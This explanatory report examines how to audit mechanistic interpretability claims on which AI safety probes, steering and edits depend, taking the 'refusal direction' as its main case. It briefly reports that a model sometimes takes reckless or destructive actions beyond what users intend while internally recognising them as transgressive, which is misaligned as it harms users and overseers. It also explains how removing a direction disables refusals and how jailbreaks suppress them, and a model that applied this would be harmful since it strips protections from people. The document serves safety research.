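# Auditing mechanistic interpretability claims before relying on them for safety

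## What an interpretability claim is and how a safeguard comes to rest on it

Mechanistic interpretability is the practice of examining and altering a neural network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. For example, nobody writes the rule by which a chat model declines to help with a crime. The model acquires that rule in training, and it is stored somewhere in the billions of numbers that make up the model.

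An interpretability claim is a statement that a named internal part of a model plays a named role in the model's behaviour. Some AI safeguards now depend on these claims, so it matters whether the evidence supports them. An audit checks that evidence by stated rules. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the explanation of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. An audit is mostly concerned with the third step.

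### Parts of a network and ways of altering them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The activations for the word "bank" differ between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. Layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, when "Mrs" appears a second time in a story, one head might pick up the surname that followed the first "Mrs". Layers also contain neurons, which are units that each output one number.

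A list of *n* activations is a point in *n*-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in that space that researchers take to stand for a concept or behaviour. For example, if enthusiastic film reviews shift the activations one way and hostile reviews shift them the other way, the difference gives a direction for sentiment. Single neurons are harder to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the features that the AI company Anthropic found in its model Claude Mythos Preview included ones labelled "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A circuit is a subset of components that researchers claim carries out a task, such as the handful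 of attention heads that complete a repeated phrase.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, for example whether a request asks for help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind takes the activations *x* at each of *n* tokens, multiplies them by learned weights *w*, averages the results and adds an offset *b*. It raises an alarm when

$$\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\Big) > \tau$$

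where σ squeezes the score to between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold τ.

Probes leave the computation alone, whereas three other operations change it. Ablation removes or zeroes a component: if a model can no longer repeat surnames once a head is gone, the head was needed for that. Steering adds or subtracts a direction or feature during a run, so that adding the sentiment direction would turn a neutral review into a glowing one. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The Colosseum is in" but copies in one activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carried something about the place. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the usual score for component *k* as

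$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

Here *M* is the model, *x*<sub>corr</sub> is the altered input (the Colosseum sentence), and *F* measures the behaviour, such as the gap between the model's scores for "Paris" and "Rome". Researchers usually take a large value as evidence that *k* contributes.

### The claim about refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked what inside a chat model makes it refuse requests. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, and compared each model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. In every model they found one direction that, when removed, largely stopped the model from refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions and, when added, made it refuse harmless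 ones. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. They concluded from the removal results that the direction is necessary for refusal, and from the addition results that it is sufficient.

This is a good example of an interpretability claim because it names a part (one direction), a role (mediating refusal) and a scope (13 models). Arditi and colleagues cautioned that the finding might not carry over to untested models, especially larger proprietary ones. They also noted that their method for finding the direction relied on heuristics, and they presented the paper more as an existence proof than as a careful study of extraction. They were unsure what the direction means. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of altering it, but the direction could equally represent "harm" or "danger".

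Later work has questioned whether refusal depends on a single direction and whether that direction represents refusal itself, and other work has audited the finding statistically. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two of these follow-ups. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, any of which can mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, and found that a model's internal signal of harm can survive a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safety training) even when the refusal disappears. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, but steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too much.

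The claim may therefore be good enough for one use and too loose for another, even though the effects that Arditi and colleagues measured still hold.

### From claim to safeguard

A safeguard comes to depend on an interpretability claim in stages. First, a researcher shows that a direction tracks or drives some behaviour in one model on one set of prompts. An engineer then uses that finding to build a safety intervention, meaning a safeguard that reads or alters the model's internals. Finally, a developer deploys the model with the intervention running, or cites the internal evidence when deciding that the model is fit for release. By then the prompts come from strangers, some of them hostile, the conversations are much longer, and the model may be a newer version. Any error in the original claim carries over into deployment, and the people who rely on the safeguard may never see the prompts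 on which the claim was tested.

Barez and colleagues name monitoring, steering and knowledge editing as the ways mechanistic understanding can support safety. The underlying interpretability claim must meet different requirements for each use.

Monitoring with a probe requires the weakest interpretability claim. The activations must contain a readable sign of the property, including on the inputs that arrive in deployment. The model need not use that sign, and Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations rather than causes. It still matters a great deal which property the sign tracks. Suppose a developer builds an alarm for harmful requests on the refusal direction. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a successful jailbreak could suppress both the refusal and the alarm, while a probe on the harmfulness direction might still detect the request.

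Steering a model or clamping a feature (holding it at a fixed value) relies on the causal claim that changing the part will change the behaviour in the intended way, at the strength the developer will use, without much damage elsewhere. In the yoga example, the direction did cause refusal, but a safeguard that added it to every conversation would make the model useless.

Removing or editing a part is the most demanding safeguard. The part must hold essentially all of the unwanted behaviour or knowledge, since whatever lies elsewhere survives the edit, and it must hold little that the model needs for other purposes. The number of directions therefore matters in practice. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* reports that multiple refusal components remain after ablation. If unwanted behaviour similarly remained after a removal, the safeguard would have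 failed, even though the original experiment had shown a large effect.

### What laboratories use

Probes are already deployed against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed this deployment. Checking every conversation with a second language model of similar capability could double the expense, but a probe adds little cost because it reuses activations the first model has already computed. The paper's best probes performed about as well as Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When a probe classified the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the uncertain 8%, the error rate was lower than that of either alone, though the error bars were wide.

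The same paper reports that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones until the team changed the probes' design, and that the improvements did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Anthropic's researchers have also combined the two kinds of monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that, on conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a linear probe paired with a small separate classifier could be more robust than the classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute. This may be partly because the mistakes of a probe and a classifier tend to differ more than those of two classifiers.

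Even so, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) write in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that probes are not widely adopted because of problems with accuracy, with locating the harm within a conversation, and with running costs. Their probe, built at Reflection AI, has about 350,000 trainable parameters and runs on a model with about 500 billion parameters. With both set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in held-out test conversations, and a language model reading the text caught 72.7%. With one extra graphics processor and 64 simultaneous users, the probe slowed the model's output by 0.6%.

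These monitors rest on modest claims. Their developers trained them on labelled examples and tested whether they sort new examples correctly, without needing to explain how the model computes anything. Pre-release reviews contain bolder claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. It adds that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. The card also has sections on automated monitoring of internal activations and on inhibiting the model's internal representations of being evaluated. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, presented its white-box analyses, which look inside the model, as part of its discussion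 of how reliable its alignment assessment is. The internal evidence helps determine how far to trust the behavioural tests.

Steering has been used as a live safeguard much more briefly. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced that in a narrow set of cases it would use steering, without telling the user, to avoid helping to develop rival frontier models, but reversed course within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction. The June card's changelog confirms that the company changed this safeguard, which now sends the request to a different model, but it does not mention steering. Users' objections rather than a technical failure seem to have ended its use, so the episode is little evidence of whether the steering worked.

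### Auditing a claim and auditing a model

These documents also use "audit" to mean an audit of a model. Anthropic's September card describes an automated behavioural audit, a broad search for bad conduct by the model, and reports that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than the company's Claude Opus 5. An audit of an interpretability claim is narrower. It checks whether the evidence shows that a particular feature, head or direction does what someone has said it does. A model could pass a behavioural audit even if a claim about its internals failed its own audit, or the reverse.

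A safeguard comes to rest on an interpretability claim when a review of a model relies on internal evidence. The June card's sentence about transgressive actions assumes that some internal signal tracks awareness of wrongdoing rather than, for example, the presence of words about rules and permissions. If the signal were mislabeled, the testers' record of destructive actions would still be accurate, but the interpretation of the model's state of mind would lose its support, along with any decision that depended on it.

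### Two explanations of one small network

Labels can be wrong even under very good conditions. Lan and colleagues open their call for common auditing standards with the example of two peer-reviewed papers that explained the same network differently, even though it was small enough to study completely.

The networks were trained to combine permutations of five items. A permutation is a way of reordering the items, and there are 120 of them. Applying one permutation and then another is always equivalent to applying a single permutation, which the network had to output when given the first two. Permutations combined this way form what mathematicians call a group. The trained networks did the task almost perfectly, so there was a definite method to discover.

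*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can represent each permutation *a* by a matrix ρ(*a*), so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their permutations. On this account, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*), and scores each candidate answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*abc*⁻¹). The trace is largest when *c* equals *ab*, because the matrix is then the identity. The evidence looked strong. Two patterns predicted by the theory accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. The weights resembled lookup tables for the right matrices, and the hidden neurons appeared to contain the product. Ablating the parts that were important under the theory destroyed performance, while ablating the rest did no harm.

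Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reproduced the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the neurons sort permutations into blocks called cosets, such as all the permutations that send item 1 to position 5. Each neuron helps to rule one block in or out, and enough of these tests together identify the answer. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest, one-dimensional case, and judged that most of the earlier evidence fit cosets equally well. They then intervened on 128 networks. Swapping the internal codes for the first and second permutations cut accuracy from 99.99% to 1%. Reversing the sign of one code cut it to zero, and reversing both left it at 100%, as the coset account predicts.

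Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both sides had described individual neurons correctly but that neither had a precise picture of how the neurons combine. They gave a fuller explanation and tested it in an unusual way. A correct explanation should let a program guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network faster than by trying every input. On 100 newly trained networks, the accuracy guaranteed using the coset explanation was always 0%. Using the new explanation took about a third as long as trying every input. It guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for roughly half of the networks, the only ones Wu and colleagues claim to understand, but nothing for most of the others.

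Lan and colleagues call the two earlier accounts partly correct but "incomparable", because of inconsistencies in method. That slightly overstates the problem, since Wu and colleagues do compare them neuron by neuron. In a smaller experiment, Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset explanation cannot hold, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. This is a bigger problem for anyone planning an audit, because it means that passing these interventions is weak evidence for an explanation, even though failing them could have exposed a bad one. The evidence was this weak even for a network with one hidden layer, a fully known task and few enough inputs to test them all, none of which is true of a chat model.

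## Writing the claim down with the assumptions it needs

Stander and colleagues could test the coset account of the permutation networks because it predicted that reversing the signs of both internal codes would leave accuracy unchanged. Many interpretability claims don't make such precise predictions, so an audit starts by restating the claim in a form that an experiment could prove wrong.

The claim "this head completes surnames" is compatible with almost any effect of altering the head. An auditor could instead write: "In this model, on short English stories that introduce a character by title and surname, zeroing this head at least halves the average probability of the right surname after the second 'Mrs'." A fall of only 10% would refute this version. It is also narrower, since it doesn't cover French stories or other models and doesn't rule out other heads doing the same job.

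*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to specify three things. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly, here the average change in probability. The intervention class is the set of alterations the claim covers, here zeroing the head. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well, here every account of the model that predicts the same effect from zeroing this head.

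### Three levels of evidence and the words that fit them

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with refusal as their example. Let *h* be the activations at some layer, and let *y* indicate whether the model refuses.

At the level of association, the researcher only observes the model. The finding is that knowing the activations helps to predict refusal:

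$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations justifies writing "refusal is decodable from this layer" but not "this layer computes refusal", because the layer might encode something that merely accompanies refusal, such as the presence of violent words.

At the level of intervention, the researcher sets the activations to a chosen value, which Pearl writes as "do", and finds that refusals become more or less common:

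$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \neq p(y)$$

The right wording is now "intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions". Writing "this is the refusal mechanism" or promising anything about new jailbreaks would still overstate the evidence.

A counterfactual claim concerns one particular run. Suppose a jailbreak succeeded on prompt *x*₀. The question is whether the model would have refused that same prompt if the activations had been different, which Joshi and colleagues write as

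$$y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0) = \text{refusal}$$

A positive answer justifies a statement about that run and nothing about other prompts.

Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps: infer from the actual run what produced its result, change one variable, and recompute with everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary activation patching performs only the second step, and that most "counterfactual" findings in the field are therefore interventional. This seems too strict for claims about activations. Without random sampling, a language model is a deterministic program whose every step researchers can inspect, so re-running the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced does show what that run would have produced. The argument is stronger for claims about concepts. The same experiment cannot show what would have happened "had the model represented the city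 as Paris", because nobody knows exactly which activations make up that representation.

In the paper's codebook, "correlates with" and "predicts" mark associational claims, "causally affects" and "mediates" mark interventional ones, and "encodes", "computes" and "*the* circuit" mark counterfactual ones. However, the paper's checklist for practitioners inconsistently gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. An auditor would do better to replace these terms with a description of the experiment.

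Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often wording goes beyond evidence. Of 185 claims they could score, from 50 papers, 53.5% used language from a higher level than the method supported. That share fell to 47.0% when they stopped counting gaps that came only from conventional phrases such as "the circuit". In 12.4% of the claims the gap was two levels, as when researchers train a probe and conclude that the model "encodes" something. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text.

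These figures depend heavily on who labels the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main labels, with some human checking. When seven language models, including Opus, labelled the same claims from a fixed prompt, their estimates ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The study also measures how claims are worded rather than whether they are true, and several groups had replicated the findings of one of the papers with inflated wording. Joshi and colleagues pick the Google DeepMind paper on probes for Gemini as an example of careful wording, because it reports where probes work and where they fail without saying what the model represents.

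### What a good score leaves untested

Choosing the right level is not enough. Switching off the mains in a house stops the music every time, but it does not show that the fuse box plays the music. Although this is a real intervention with a consistent result, it does not identify the cause because too many explanations fit that result.

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a result to single out the part of the model named in the claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers routinely report a validation score in place of these assumptions. The score measures what changed when the researchers intervened, but attributing that change to one mechanism rather than another depends on the assumptions. The table shows the assumptions Lin and Liu list for four common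 methods.

| Method | Usual score | What must also be true | Why a good score is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the output after the patch | The named parts cover every causal route; the patch does not activate routes that are normally idle; the metric captures the behaviour | The effect may travel through a parallel or idle route |
| Sparse autoencoders | Change in behaviour when a feature is steered | The features are the model's own units, not one of many possible rewritings; they do not split into simpler ones; each stands for one concept; none that matters is missing | A feature can affect behaviour without being a natural unit |
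| Causal abstraction | Agreement between the network and a proposed algorithm | The match survives interventions; the search found a real match rather than an artefact | The search procedure may have learned a spurious match |
| Probing with ablation | Change in behaviour after the ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; the ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects the concept | A lack of effect may mean that the concept is spread out, not absent |

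Some of these assumptions have failed in practice. Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that patching a subspace can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Lin and Liu also cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one. Features in the larger SAE also broke down into combinations of features from the smaller one. A developer who clamps a feature labelled "security bypass" therefore cannot assume that an SAE of another size would contain that feature.

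### When many explanations fit perfectly

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how many explanations of the same network can pass the usual tests. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "first without second" and "second without first". An explanation has to say which method the network uses and where in the network the computation happens.

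One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They then worked in the opposite direction, taking two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that matched them. Both algorithms fit, with 159 perfect matches in total.

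This is non-identifiability, meaning that incompatible explanations can all meet the criteria for a valid one. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations.

It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. This implies at least as many for the whole network only if the earlier layers also contain a valid circuit, which they could not check. They put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale. That is reasonable for an auditor, although toy networks with a lot of spare capacity may well be an unusually bad case.

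Méloux and colleagues accept that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation predicts and controls behaviour well enough. Whether it matters depends on the safeguard. An alarm based on one direction can work even if other directions would have worked equally well, but removing a circuit fails if a second circuit can also produce the unwanted behaviour. Joshi and colleagues similarly suggest that classification needs only a representation in which a straight boundary still separates the classes, while steering needs the right subspace and editing knowledge needs the individual elements.

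### How permissive causal abstraction is

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the core requirement as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, and *i* is an intervention on the network. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω does the same for interventions. The two sides are equal when applying *i* to the network and translating the resulting state gives the same state as applying the translated intervention to the algorithm.

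The main example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and compares the results. To test whether a network works this way, researchers take the activations that supposedly encode the left pair's result, replace them with those from another input, and check whether the network's answer is the one the algorithm predicts. The share of cases where it is gives the interchange intervention accuracy.

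The result depends on which translations the researcher allows. An earlier team that included Geiger could not find groups of neurons that matched the two verdicts in a network trained on this task. They found a match after rotating the activations, which is a simple linear change of coordinates.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under a few conditions. The main ones are that every layer preserves enough information to recover the input, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps. Intuitively, when a layer still contains the whole input, a flexible enough translation can itself do the computation that we attribute to the network.

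The experiments also tested networks that cannot do the task, which the theorem does not cover. The task is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where a language model should answer "Juana". With a flexible translation, a proposed algorithm for this task reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random, untrained weights. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

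In another experiment, the flexible translation failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect match in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, though their learned translations did work on new test examples when the training and test sentences could share names.

The charge therefore holds against unrestricted causal abstraction, which most researchers don't use. Most allow only linear translations, and Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a suitable class of translations. They also report that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. That makes linearity a sensible working assumption, but the written claim should still state it.

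*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm does not establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented. If a safeguard alters one location, the claim must also specify which activations represent which variable.

### Do published papers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu examined ten papers, including several of the best known in the field, along four dimensions:

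- whether the abstract makes an explicit causal claim with a stated basis, an explicit one without, an implicit one, or only a claim of association;
- whether the main text sets out identification assumptions in a dedicated section, partly, or not at all;
- whether the paper contains a test that could falsify them;
- whether it treats a validation score as causal support without separating the score from the assumptions.

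None of the ten papers had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Eight abstracts made implicit causal claims, and the other two made explicit ones without stating a basis for them. No paper had a falsification test, and three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five papers substituted a validation score for the assumptions, and three did so partly. The other two papers, which kept the two separate, were written mainly to criticise such scores.

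Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders. Again no paper had a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 substituted a validation metric, depending on how disagreements were resolved. Under the stricter rule, all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction made this substitution, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu think that published work on how patching fails has made researchers in that area more careful.

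The coders often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.56 on the type of claim, 0.52 on falsifiability, 0.43 on substitution and 0.26 on disclosure. When another coder repeated the work, agreement with the earlier verdicts on disclosure was 0.08. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement strengthens their case, since papers with clear assumptions would be easy to code. The disagreement could equally mean that their coding rules are vague.

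A more serious weakness is that the coders of the 30 papers read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. An abstract would not include a section of the main text, so the coders were almost certain to find none. The evidence that such sections are missing comes instead from the ten-paper audit, which searched the main texts. That audit had only one coder and a hand-picked sample. Lin and Liu say that neither audit estimates how common the problem is. Their case rests mostly on the logical point that a causal claim needs assumptions, and the audits show little more than that some prominent papers leave them out.

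### Five requirements and three objections

The remedy they propose comes from econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect must explain early on why their data can reveal it. A paper on interpretability should:

1. State in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or a claim of association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the identification strategy, meaning the way the evidence is supposed to single out the cause.
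3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test that could falsify it, an analysis of how the results change if it fails, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu exempt researchers from the protocol if they describe their results without causal vocabulary. This is their reply to the possible objection that interpretability is engineering and only results matter. The exemption is too generous where safety is concerned, because a developer who deletes a feature to prevent some behaviour relies on a causal claim however the paper words it.

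Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task carries over to deployment only if the test rules out explanations of the model's internals that would succeed on the test but fail in deployment. As an example, they cite SAE probes that stopped working when the data changed. They concede that extensive robustness testing partly solves the problem. But there are too many possible tests to run them all, and stating the assumptions helps auditors choose among them.

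Under the protocol, authors write down the assumptions their interventions already rely on, which they can do in plain English. The protocol does not impose a causal framework, so authors can follow it even though the field has not agreed on one.

The worry that researchers will disclose assumptions only for show is harder to dismiss. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish substantive statements from boilerplate, and they supply templates for each method. But templates also make boilerplate easier to write, and Lin and Liu's own coders struggled to agree on what counts as disclosure. The fourth requirement protects best against this, because it makes researchers name a result that would count against their claim, which an auditor can then look for.

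### Rewriting the refusal claim

Arditi and colleagues wrote that a single direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". They calculated the direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. They tested necessity by removing the direction at every layer and token.

Under the first requirement, this is a causal claim at the level of intervention. "Sufficient" is fair if it means that adding the direction induces refusals on the harmless prompts tested. "Necessary" is harder to defend. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a claim about individual prompts, and an average over 100 prompts cannot establish that. Many readers will also take "necessary" to mean that the model has no other way to refuse.

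For the second requirement, the identification strategy is to compare each model with and without the alteration on the same prompts, so that nothing else differs. The third and fourth then call for a list of assumptions along with what would count against each:

1. *The refusal score detects refusals.* It would count against this if human readers found that many apparent acts of compliance were evasive or incoherent.
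2. *Removing the direction does not simply damage the model.* A large fall in performance on ordinary tasks would count against this, as would a similar loss of refusals after removing an unrelated direction.
3. *The removal takes out everything that refusal depends on.* The components that survived ablation in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* already count against this.
4. *No other direction does the same job.* *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), the study that found cones of directions, also found several directions that barely affect one another and still influence refusal more than random ones do. Each additional direction had a weaker effect, so there may not be many.
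5. *The direction represents refusal.* Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal leaves this open. According to *Minionese*, they found the first direction at the tokens of the instruction and the second at the tokens just after it.

The fifth requirement shows which of these failures matter. If the score is unreliable or the removal damages the model, the measured effect is in doubt. If the removal is incomplete, the direction could still be useful for steering, but deleting it may not eliminate refusal. If there are other such directions, the word "single" is wrong, but the measured effect still holds. An error about what the direction represents matters most to a developer who wants to build an alarm on it.

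With these qualifications, the claim might read: "In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing one difference-in-means direction at every layer and token largely stops the model from refusing 100 harmful instructions, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Other directions can also influence refusal, and this one may represent harmfulness."

Before running a new test, an auditor would replace "largely" with a number and record that number with a date, which is the core of preregistration. The auditor should also limit "refusal" to refusals made for safety reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that the directions for safety refusals cluster together, separate from the directions for cases where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague to answer.

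## Running the causal checks and their controls

Once the claim is written down, the auditor can start intervening on the model. Auditors usually find which parts matter, test whether the behaviour depends on them, and then repeat these steps under control conditions where the claim predicts little or no effect.

### Activation patching

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides patching into three runs. The clean run uses the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the corrupted run uses the Colosseum prompt. The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one activation with its value from the clean run.

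A raw change in the output is hard to compare across prompts, because the model may be much surer of some answers than others. Zhang and Nanda therefore divide it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{effect}(k) = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

*LD* is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". Suppose *LD* is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching component *k*. The effect is then 3/6, so the patch restored half of the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change *LD*, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value.

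The ratio can mislead because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the denominator can be close to zero and a patched run can overshoot the clean one. If the logit difference is 0.2 in the clean run and 0.1 in the corrupted run, a patch that raises it to 0.5 scores 4, although the model barely distinguished the two cities even in the clean run. An auditor should also check the raw differences and exclude prompts on which the model has no clear preference.

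A high score shows that the activation carries information that differs between the two prompts and that later layers use, but it does not identify that information. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in city, country, language and age, and the patch changes all of these at once.

### How the set-up changes the answer

Researchers choose how to corrupt the prompt, how to measure the effect and how much of the network to patch at a time. Zhang and Nanda varied these choices on tasks that other teams had already studied, and the parts of the network that appeared important changed with them.

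Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One swaps the key words for similar ones, as with the two landmarks. The other adds random noise to the numbers that represent those words, with a spread three times their natural variation. An influential earlier study had used noise and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle layers. They repeated that experiment with 145 pairs of prompts. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, but with swapped words that peak almost vanished. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

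Their second test used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should finish with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already worked out by hand which attention heads in GPT-2 small do this, so Zhang and Nanda checked whether each corruption method could find 13 of those heads. When they measured effects on the probability of the right name, each method found six heads, but the two sets differed. Swapping found one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output, while noise found none of them. Of the two heads that detect the repeated name, noise found one and swapping found neither.

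Noise also made one of the helpful heads look harmful. On normal prompts, this head attends to the first "John" when the second one appears, but this pattern largely disappears under noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur in ordinary use, so its mechanisms break down. They call their evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did.

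Measuring the logit difference instead of the probability raised the count to seven heads with swapped words and eight with noise. The extra head found with swapped words pushes against the right answer. Probability can miss such heads because it has little room to fall when it is already near zero in the corrupted run. Results also depend on how much is patched. Restoring several neighbouring layers together gave a more pronounced peak than restoring each alone and adding up the effects.

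Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words and measuring the logit difference. This is sensible, but even that combination found only seven of the 13 heads, so patching one head at a time is a poor basis for claiming that a circuit is complete. Lan and colleagues suggest that auditors patch with several sets of prompts and record how the outcome varies. If a head matters under one reasonable set-up but not another, the written claim should name the set-up.

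### Necessity, sufficiency and minimality

Patching produces a list of candidates. The next tests ask how much of the behaviour depends on them. Barez and colleagues define two scores for a set of components *S*:

$$\text{Necessity}(S) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[M_{\text{without } S}]}{\mathbb{E}[M_{\text{intact}}]} \qquad \text{Sufficiency}(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[M_{\text{only } S}]}{\mathbb{E}[M_{\text{intact}}]}$$

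*M* measures performance on the behaviour, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts. To get the model "without *S*", the researcher replaces the activations of *S* with reference values, such as zeros or activations from a corrupted prompt. To get "only *S*", the researcher replaces all the other activations instead.

Suppose the intact model gives the right surname after "Mrs" an average probability of 0.8. If removing the head that supposedly completes these surnames cuts this to 0.2, the necessity score is 0.75. If the head alone, with everything outside it set to reference values, produces a probability of only 0.1, the sufficiency score is 0.125. The model relies heavily on the head, but the head depends on other components to complete the surname.

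A high necessity score shows that the model relies on *S* under this kind of ablation, but not why. A head that passes on the text of the prompt, for example, would score highly on almost every task. A low score is ambiguous too, because other components sometimes take over when one is missing. If two heads can each complete the surname, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look irrelevant until someone removes them together.

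A high sufficiency score shows that *S* can produce the behaviour against the chosen background. This test is stricter than the one Arditi and colleagues used when they called the refusal direction sufficient, because they added the direction to a model whose other parts were all working.

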